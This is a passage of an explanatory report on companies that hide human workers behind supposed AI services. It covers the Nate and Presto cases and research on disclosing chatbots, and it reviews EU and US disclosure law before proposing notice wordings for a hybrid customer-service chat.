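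In April 2025, the US Justice Department charged Nate's former chief executive, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud, each carrying a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. *A tech CEO has been charged with fraud* (Morris, 2025) reports that the indictment puts the app's true automation rate at "effectively zero percent". The indictment alleges that Saniger hired hundreds of contractors overseas to complete purchases, and that the technology he had bought was never able to complete them consistently. It also mentions bots that automated some transactions, so the rate may not have been zero throughout the app's life. These are prosecutors' allegations and not findings by a court.

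In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled a case against Presto Automation, which sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order-takers. The SEC found that the vast majority of orders through the version Presto developed itself had needed human intervention. It ordered the company not to break the rules again but imposed no fine.

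Presto's system was closer to silent handoff than Nate's. A driver spoke to what sounded like a machine, and a person in another country could correct the order without the driver knowing. The restaurants had more at stake in the claim of full automation than the drivers did, because a chain that believed it could have misjudged what would happen to its orders if Presto ran short of workers.

Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan worker, testified to the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project that publishes workers' accounts of their jobs. According to AllMind AI's *AI "Companion Bots" Actually Run by Exploited Kenyans, Worker Claims*, Asia reported that a subcontractor had hired him to impersonate chatbots in intimate conversations. He played three to five invented characters a day, had to type at least 40 words a minute, and earned 5 cents per message. A confidentiality agreement forbade him to discuss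 the work.

This is one man's account, which AllMind AI's article briefly summarizes for investors. It is also unclear from the description what the users believed. They may have taken the invented character for an AI or for a real person with that name and photograph. They would have credited an AI with Asia's skill at conversation only if they thought they were chatting with one. Either way, they would have told a stranger things they might not have wanted him to read.

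| Case | What people did | Who was misled, on the available account | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate | Nearly all purchases, according to the indictment | Investors and customers | Criminal charges against the former chief executive |
| Presto Automation | Stepped in on the vast majority of orders through its own system | Investors | Settlement with the SEC, without a fine |
| Companion chat | Wrote the messages, according to one worker | Users | Public testimony |

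### Misled investors and misled users

The two official cases concern what companies told investors. To prove securities fraud, prosecutors need to show that a false statement mattered to someone deciding whether to invest. They do not need to ask shoppers how reliable they thought the AI was, so the cases contain almost no evidence about users' trust, although they do contain good evidence of how much work people did.

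The share of human work still limits how far a user could have overrated the AI. For Lisa, the limit was roughly 16 percentage points. If the indictment is right about Nate, the software could rarely complete a purchase and people did close to 100 percent of the work, so a customer who credited the AI with every successful order would have been wrong about nearly all of them.

Customers may not have thought this way. Someone who wanted a pair of sneakers may have had no view on what Nate's software could do.

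The clearest harms to Nate's customers had little to do with overtrust, since they could affect even someone who knew how good the AI was. The Information reports that the app sometimes placed orders hours after the customer pressed the button, by which time a size could have sold out or a discount ended. Contractors also had to handle contact and payment details that customers may have expected only software to process.

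Delay also helps explain where concealment is practical. Nate's customers did not have to watch the purchase, so a person had time to complete it. Users of companion apps expect replies at the speed of human typing. At a drive-through, a person only has to correct an order while the customer is still speaking. It would be much harder to hide a person behind a chatbot that writes a detailed page in a few seconds, unless that person only approved or edited a model's text.

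These cases can't show how common concealment is, because they are a selected sample. Nate became known after people with inside knowledge spoke to a reporter, and Asia spoke despite a confidentiality agreement. A company that successfully hides human work and keeps its workers and investors happy will not appear in the record. Counting the known cases would therefore underestimate the total by an unknown amount, unless some of the stories are false.

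### Builder.ai and the 700 engineers

At least one widely repeated story of concealed human work was false. When the software company Builder.ai collapsed in 2025, many news outlets reported that 700 engineers in India had posed as its AI, Natasha. The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer repeated the story, then corrected it a week later in *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"*, after its author interviewed several of the company's former engineers.

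They described a working system, built by about 15 engineers, that used the language models GPT and Claude to plan software, write tests for it and generate the code. Builder.ai did also employ between 500 and 1,000 outside developers, through contractors in India and other countries, to build apps for its clients. According to the newsletter, the number 700 probably came from this group. The Financial Times traced the claim itself to a post on X by a cryptocurrency enthusiast with no record of reporting.

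The engineers have an interest in this version, since the story could damage their careers, but other evidence supports them. In 2021 the company advertised that Natasha and a "network of geeks" would build customers' apps together, which disclosed the human work, though vaguely. The newsletter also points out that hundreds of people typing code by hand would have taken 10 to 30 minutes to answer a request, too long to pass for software. By 2024, using a real coding AI would also have been easier than faking one.

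The company's management was still accused of deception, but over sales rather than who wrote the code. Lenders seized the company's remaining cash after an audit indicated that it had misled investors about revenue. According to the Financial Times, the company cut its revenue figure for 2024 from $220 million to about $55 million, and for 2023 from $180 million to about $45 million.

False reports of hidden human work can also distort trust in an AI. A reader who believed the headlines would have credited people with code that a model wrote, and so underrated Natasha.

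## What users should be told about who answered

Customers can mistake an employee's work for an AI's, or the reverse. Accurate information about who answered would prevent both. A company that uses both employees and AI to answer customers could label every answer, give one notice at the start of the chat, or say nothing as long as the answers are good.

### Labels, a single notice, or silence

The case for labelling every answer is that customers use answers one at a time. Someone who asks about a contract, roaming and a doubled bill needs to know which of the three replies the AI wrote to learn what it is good at. In the phone example, knowing who wrote each reply roughly doubles the number of errors a customer finds with ten checks. In the investment game with bots, icons on individual partners corrected much of the misjudgment that general knowledge about the bots had not.

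Labels create clutter, however, and people stop noticing messages they see constantly. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) call this "banner blindness". A company could reduce it by labeling only what employees write, which was about one reply in six in Lisa's chats. Another objection is that the notices raised employees' workload by 38 to 70 percent in the Lisa field test.

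Answers written jointly by an AI and an employee are harder to label. "Checked by an employee" could mean that someone spent ten minutes reviewing the customer's account or approved a draft with one click. If employees approve drafts without reading them closely, the label gives customers false confidence in the answers. The label also appears only after an employee has read the customer's message, too late for customers who would have left something out if they had known.

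A notice at the start of the chat reaches that customer in time. It is also easy to provide, because most chatbots in the European Union already have to identify themselves as AI at that point, and adding a sentence about employees takes little space.

A notice such as "Our staff may help with your question" is too vague. It is equally true of a company that hands off 2 percent of its questions and one that hands off 60 percent, though hidden help could inflate the AI's record far more at the second company. Lisa's welcome notice left viewers of the test videos divided over whether a person had taken part. A notice that names the kinds of questions employees answer should work better, because people who know the exact selection rule can largely correct for it.

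One argument for not telling customers who answered is that they came for a correct answer, and the company is responsible for it whoever typed it. A bank's customers don't expect to learn which clerk drafted a letter, and some users seem to feel the same way about chat. In eight interviews for *Understanding users' responses to disclosed vs. undisclosed customer service chatbots* (2024), people cared about a friendly tone and a willingness to help, regardless of whether the representative was artificial. Not telling customers also saves the company extra work.

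But the bank's customers know that a person wrote the letter, while a customer under silent handoff holds a false belief about the AI. That belief can harm the customer when the employees go home or the customer switches to another product. Good answers also don't protect privacy. A customer who describes an illness or a debt to what seems to be software has told an employee about it. Lisa's customers wrote differently when they knew an employee might read their messages, but it is unknown whether anyone would have withheld private details.

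### What users say they want

No independent survey appears to have asked customers whether they want to know when a person answers in an AI's name. The surveys that lawmakers cite are about access to people. *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, cites a poll by the research group Data for Progress in which 70 percent of Americans found it frustrating to deal with automated phone systems in place of live staff. It also cites a survey of 594 consumers, in which 81 percent would rather wait a minute or more for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately, and 57 percent thought companies used such assistants mainly to save money or eliminate jobs. The second survey was not independent, since the writer who reported it in Forbes said it was their own company's work.

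People who would wait for a human presumably want to know when one is answering. Their preference also gives companies a reason to say that a human is answering, even when none is.

Research on news offers better evidence about the form of a notice, because participants saw real examples before stating a preference. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared articles with no label, a one-line label, and a detailed account of how journalists had used AI. The articles covered politics and lifestyle, and AI had played either a small or a large part in them. About two-thirds of participants preferred the detailed version, and most of those who preferred one line wanted to be able to open the details. The study also describes a trade-off between readers' desire for transparency and their trust in AI-assisted news, so a company that gives people the disclosure they ask for may still lose some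 of their trust.

These results support using a short label that customers can click for more detail. They apply only partly to customer service, because a news reader has more time than someone with an unexpected bill. The labels also disclosed AI help with human work, whereas in a silent handoff a human takes over from the AI without the user being told.

### Admitting that an agent is a machine

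Far more experiments have tested what happens when a company admits that a seemingly human agent is a chatbot. Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt (2021), in *Trust me, I'm a bot*, asked people to imagine moving house and contacting their electricity supplier to transfer their contract. Participants read a chat with an agent called Leon. At the end, half learned that Leon was a chatbot, and the other half were told only that they could close the window.

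In the first experiment, with 201 people, Leon always solved the problem. The stakes were high for some participants, because a failed transfer would have put them on a much more expensive rate. In the second experiment, with 197 people, Leon failed in some chats.

In the first experiment in *The impact of providing non-human identity cues about sales agents* (De Cicco, Elmashhara and colleagues, 2025), 160 people used a working chatbot to order a meal from a fictional delivery service. For about half of them, the chatbot said "I am a chatbot" before "I am here to guide you through your choice". For the rest, it left out the first sentence. The table gives average trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

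| Situation | Whom people rated | Not told | Told it was a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract transferred, low stakes | Leon | 6.33 | 6.26 |
| Contract transferred, high stakes | Leon | 6.56 | 6.10 |
| Contract transferred, second experiment | Leon | 6.28 | 6.27 |
| Transfer failed, second experiment | Leon | 3.55 | 4.06 |
| Meal ordered | The delivery company | 5.26 | 4.81 |

Disclosure lowered trust when the stakes were high and in the meal order, made no significant difference to trust when a low-stakes transfer succeeded, and raised trust after a failure. After a failure, people rated Leon about equally competent with and without disclosure (3.12 and 3.13), but they rated its integrity higher with disclosure (4.58, compared with 3.77). Mozafari and colleagues suggest that knowing the agent is a chatbot helps customers understand why it failed.

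Both teams' statistical models also linked lower trust to a weaker intention to stay with the electricity supplier or buy from the delivery service. But participants only said what they would do, and did not spend or cancel anything.

The effects are less certain than the averages make them look. Participants who weren't told what Leon was already leaned towards thinking it was a chatbot, rating it 3.02 on average on a scale from 1 (chatbot) to 7 (human), so the disclosure confirmed a suspicion for many participants. The differences between high and low stakes (p = 0.085) and between failure and success (p = 0.104) were not statistically significant by the usual standard. In the meal experiment, participants were 22 years old on average, and nearly all knew that the delivery service was invented.

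In two further experiments by De Cicco and colleagues, the loss of trust disappeared when people perceived the chatbot as warm and sociable. It occurred mainly among people who regarded machines as inferior to humans, and for them only when the notice came during the chat rather than before it. A 194-person experiment in *Understanding users' responses to disclosed vs. undisclosed customer service chatbots* found no significant effects of disclosure.

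Texas A&M University's *Research finds hotel booking chatbots can 'creep out' customers* describes a survey of 340 British adults who had booked hotels through chatbots. Disclosure was associated with less discomfort about inaccurate answers but more discomfort about seeming dishonesty. The first result fits the finding that people judge a failure more kindly when they know a machine caused it, but a survey is weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment.

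People who disclose using AI are also trusted less. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) summarises 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann with more than 5,000 participants. Students' trust fell by 16 percent when they learned that a professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a company 18 percent less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20 percent less. Trust still fell when participants were familiar with AI, and when the disclosure added that a human had reviewed the AI's output. It fell most when somebody else exposed the AI use.

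### Why admitting human help may work differently

When a company ends silent handoff, customers who already know they are using a chatbot learn that a person is helping. In the high-stakes version of the electricity experiment, people rated Leon as less competent after learning that it was a machine (6.16, compared with 6.75). If customers expect more competence from people, learning that an employee was involved could make them trust the answer more.

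The same news should make customers trust the AI less. Most of these experiments measured trust in the agent or the company and counted a drop as a loss. If customers had overrated the AI, the drop is a correction, but these studies did not compare people's estimates of the AI's accuracy with its real accuracy.

The trust penalty that Schilke and Reimann found for disclosing AI use may not apply to a phone company's hybrid service either. AI use can look like a shortcut when a professor admits to it, whereas a phone company that discloses its employees' involvement is revealing extra effort. Their test of the "human reviewed" wording comes closest to a hybrid service, but it compared AI work that a human had checked with work that people believed was human. A phone company needs to know how customers react to "AI, checked by an employee" when they would otherwise have assumed that the AI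 worked alone.

Customers may also react badly to human help, because they may feel watched or suspect that the company's AI is worse than it claims. Messages were slightly more negative after Lisa's welcome notice, which is weak evidence of such a reaction. Of Schilke and Reimann's findings, the one about exposure seems the most likely to apply to human help, since a company that hides its employees can also be caught. But they tested hidden AI, and customers might be more or less forgiving of a hidden person.

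### What the law requires

None of the main rules on chatbot disclosure in the European Union or the United States requires a company to tell customers when a person is answering in an AI's name. The rules exist to stop machines from passing as people.

| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 | When a chatbot has to identify itself | Notice that a person is answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Applies since 2 August 2026 | Always, unless it is obvious | Not required |
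| California's bot law | In force | When hiding it would deceive someone in order to make a sale or win a vote | Not required |
| California's AB 1609 | Applies from 1 January 2027 | When a reasonable customer would probably take it for a person | Not required, but customers can ask for a person |
| Maine's chatbot law | In force since September 2025 | When a reasonable consumer could take it for a person | None reported |
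| New York City's proposed rule | Proposed in October 2026 | Whenever a business uses automated customer service | None reported, but customers could ask for a person |

Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems or market them under their own name, to ensure that people know they are interacting with AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 but left the duty to identify chatbots in place, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin. The only grace period under Article 50 was for adding machine-readable marks to the output of older systems. It ended on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*,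 which also gives the maximum fine as 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

In its non-binding guidelines, the European Commission says Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act is meant to help people avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust. Silent handoff works against that purpose. When a service mixes AI and human replies, the Commission expects the company to disclose which replies came from AI. It makes an exception for AI text that a person has properly reviewed and sent, if that person is the one mainly talking to the customer.

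On this reading, an employee who has openly taken over a chat can send an AI draft without a label. The exception probably doesn't cover an employee who approves drafts behind a chatbot like Lisa, because the customer is talking to Lisa. Under the guidelines, companies also shouldn't treat the mere possibility of human review as a way to avoid the duty.

If a company labels each AI reply, customers can work out that people wrote the others. But in most cases the guidelines also accept a single prominent notice before the chat. A company could put "You are chatting with AI" at the top, let employees answer a third of the questions, and apparently comply with Article 50(1). That notice can strengthen the false belief that AI wrote every reply, as Lisa's introduction as an automated chatbot may have done.

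California's 2018 bot law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, is narrower. It bans using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only when the aim is to deceive the person in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. The law defines a bot as an account where a person is responsible for none, or almost none, of the actions. A hybrid service might fall outside that definition. If so, a company that used more people behind its chatbot would have less of a duty to disclose that it was a chatbot. *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have amended the law, but a committee held it that August.

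California's new law on customer-service chatbots avoids this problem, since its definition of a chatbot does not depend on how much people contribute. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They may not present a chatbot as human, and during business hours they must let customers ask for a person. The business must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

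A customer who asks for a person and gets one usually knows about the handoff, so the right to request a person should make announced handoffs more common. It does not cover cases where an employee steps in without a request. AB 1609 also exempts telephone services that comply with certain state service standards, so a phone company might not have to follow it.

Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that a similar New York City proposal would require businesses to disclose automated customer service, offer a person as an alternative, and avoid giving irrelevant or incorrect information. The ban on incorrect information could give companies a reason to have people check more answers, but Sundaram mentions no requirement to tell users about those checks.

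Other state laws follow the same pattern. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025), another law firm's briefing, describes Maine's rule that businesses must tell consumers they are not dealing with a live human if a reasonable consumer couldn't tell. Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which imitate friends or partners. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, report that these laws are in effect in New York, California and Hawaii and the other nine start in 2027. The law firm ZwillGen says all twelve require some disclosure that the companion is an AI. Such a disclosure would be false for any message a worker typed in the AI's place, as Michael Geoffrey Asia described doing.

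### Deception and privacy law

General consumer law may cover what the chatbot rules leave out. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. EU law on unfair commercial practices has a similar test. "You are chatting with an automated chatbot" is false when an employee is typing, so the main question is whether having a human on the other end matters to the customer's decisions.

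Knowing that a human answered could plainly affect a customer's decisions if the customer is paying for AI. This is harder to show for a free support chat that solves the problem, unless the customer would have withheld something from a human reader. The fraud cases over Nate and Presto Automation do not settle the question, because they depended on what investors believed.

A 2026 FTC lawsuit involving the answer service Pearl gives companies little guidance on claims about human involvement. Michigan Public's *FTC accuses AI search engine of 'rampant consumer deception'* reports that Pearl advertises AI-generated answers, with people handling follow-up questions and checking facts. The reported charges concern unexpected subscription fees, not whether people do the checking. A company that falsely promised expert review would still face an obvious risk under the general test, since customers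 may pay for the service because of that promise.

Privacy law offers customers some protection, though often only through documents that few of them read. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to explain why it collects personal data and which recipients, or kinds of recipient, will get it. The EU's Court of Justice held in a 2023 case involving the Finnish bank Pankki S that employees who handle data on their employer's instructions are not "recipients". A company whose own staff read the chats may therefore be able to comply without mentioning those staff. If it uses an outside contractor, it must disclose at least that kind of recipient, but usually a privacy policy is enough. These disclosures would not tell a customer that a person wrote a particular reply.

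### Which belief each notice corrects

Different notices correct different beliefs, so a company has to decide which mistakes it most wants to prevent.

| Notice | Belief it corrects | What the customer still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the chat | Only software reads and answers messages | Which answers people wrote, and how many |
| When an employee steps in | The AI wrote the next reply | Whether the employee used an AI draft, and when the AI resumes |
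| On each answer | The AI produced this answer by itself | How well the AI would have answered the questions that employees took |
| Published handoff rate, with accuracy by who answered | The AI earned the service's whole record | Who wrote the answer on the screen |

Only the opening notice comes early enough to protect a customer's privacy, because an employee who steps in has normally read the chat already. To judge a particular answer, a customer needs the takeover notice or the label. The takeover notice works well if the employee stays until the end, but labels are clearer if the AI and employees alternate.

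Labels that show who answered can still leave customers overestimating the AI. In the phone example, customers see 93.5 percent accuracy when the handoff is silent. With perfect labels, they can separate out the AI's own answers, 95 percent of which are right. A customer who ignores the questions employees took would therefore rate the AI slightly higher with labels than without them, though its real accuracy on all questions is 81.5 percent. The labels do correct the belief that the AI explains 90 percent of bills correctly, because the customer no longer has any evidence that it can explain one.

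If a company publishes its handoff rate and separate accuracy figures for the AI and its human staff, users still can't tell how well the AI would have done on the questions it handed off. The company would also have to publish the AI's results on a sample of those questions.

The company should also give separate figures for contracts and bills, because customers may disregard a single overall figure that doesn't match what they see.

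How much a company should disclose depends on how often people step in and how much harm a wrong answer could do. A notice at the start is probably enough if employees answer 2 percent of questions about store hours, but the case for labeling human answers is much stronger if they answer a third of billing questions. The Commission's guidelines call for repeated reminders that an agent is AI in areas such as health, finance, legal advice and complaints. Companies could use the same list to decide where to label human answers.

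### A sample wording

The following notices are for the phone company in the example. They haven't been tested in an experiment, so the company should check what customers understand from them.

| Where it appears | Wording |
|---|---|
| Before the first message | "You are chatting with AI. It answers routine questions by itself. Most questions about bills go to our employees, who can read this whole chat. Short messages are fine." |
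| When an employee steps in | "An employee is writing the next reply." |
| Under each reply | "Written by AI", "Written by AI, checked by an employee" or "Written by an employee" |
| On a page that opens from the label | "Last month, AI answered 70 percent of questions by itself, and 95 percent of those answers were right. Employees answered the rest, mostly about bills, and 90 percent of their answers were right. When we tested AI on a sample of the questions employees answered, it got 50 percent right." |
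| When no employees are available | "Our employees are back at 8 a.m. Until then, AI answers every question. It gets about half of billing questions wrong." |

The opening notice uses "AI" because, under the guidelines, a vague word such as "assistant" is not enough by itself. It mentions bills so that customers know roughly how the company selects questions. It also states that employees can read the chat, so that customers know this before they type anything private. The sentence about short messages follows a suggestion from the Lisa study for limiting the extra work that notices create.

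The label "Checked" needs a strict meaning. For published articles, the European Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge, which excludes a quick check of spelling or format. A phone company could apply that standard by reserving the label for drafts that an employee has compared with the customer's account. A draft that an employee only clicked to send would keep the label "Written by AI".

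The night-time notice matters most for preventing harm because it appears when a customer's good experience with billing answers no longer predicts whether the next one will be good. A company unwilling to display this notice has good reason to let the AI decline billing questions until morning.
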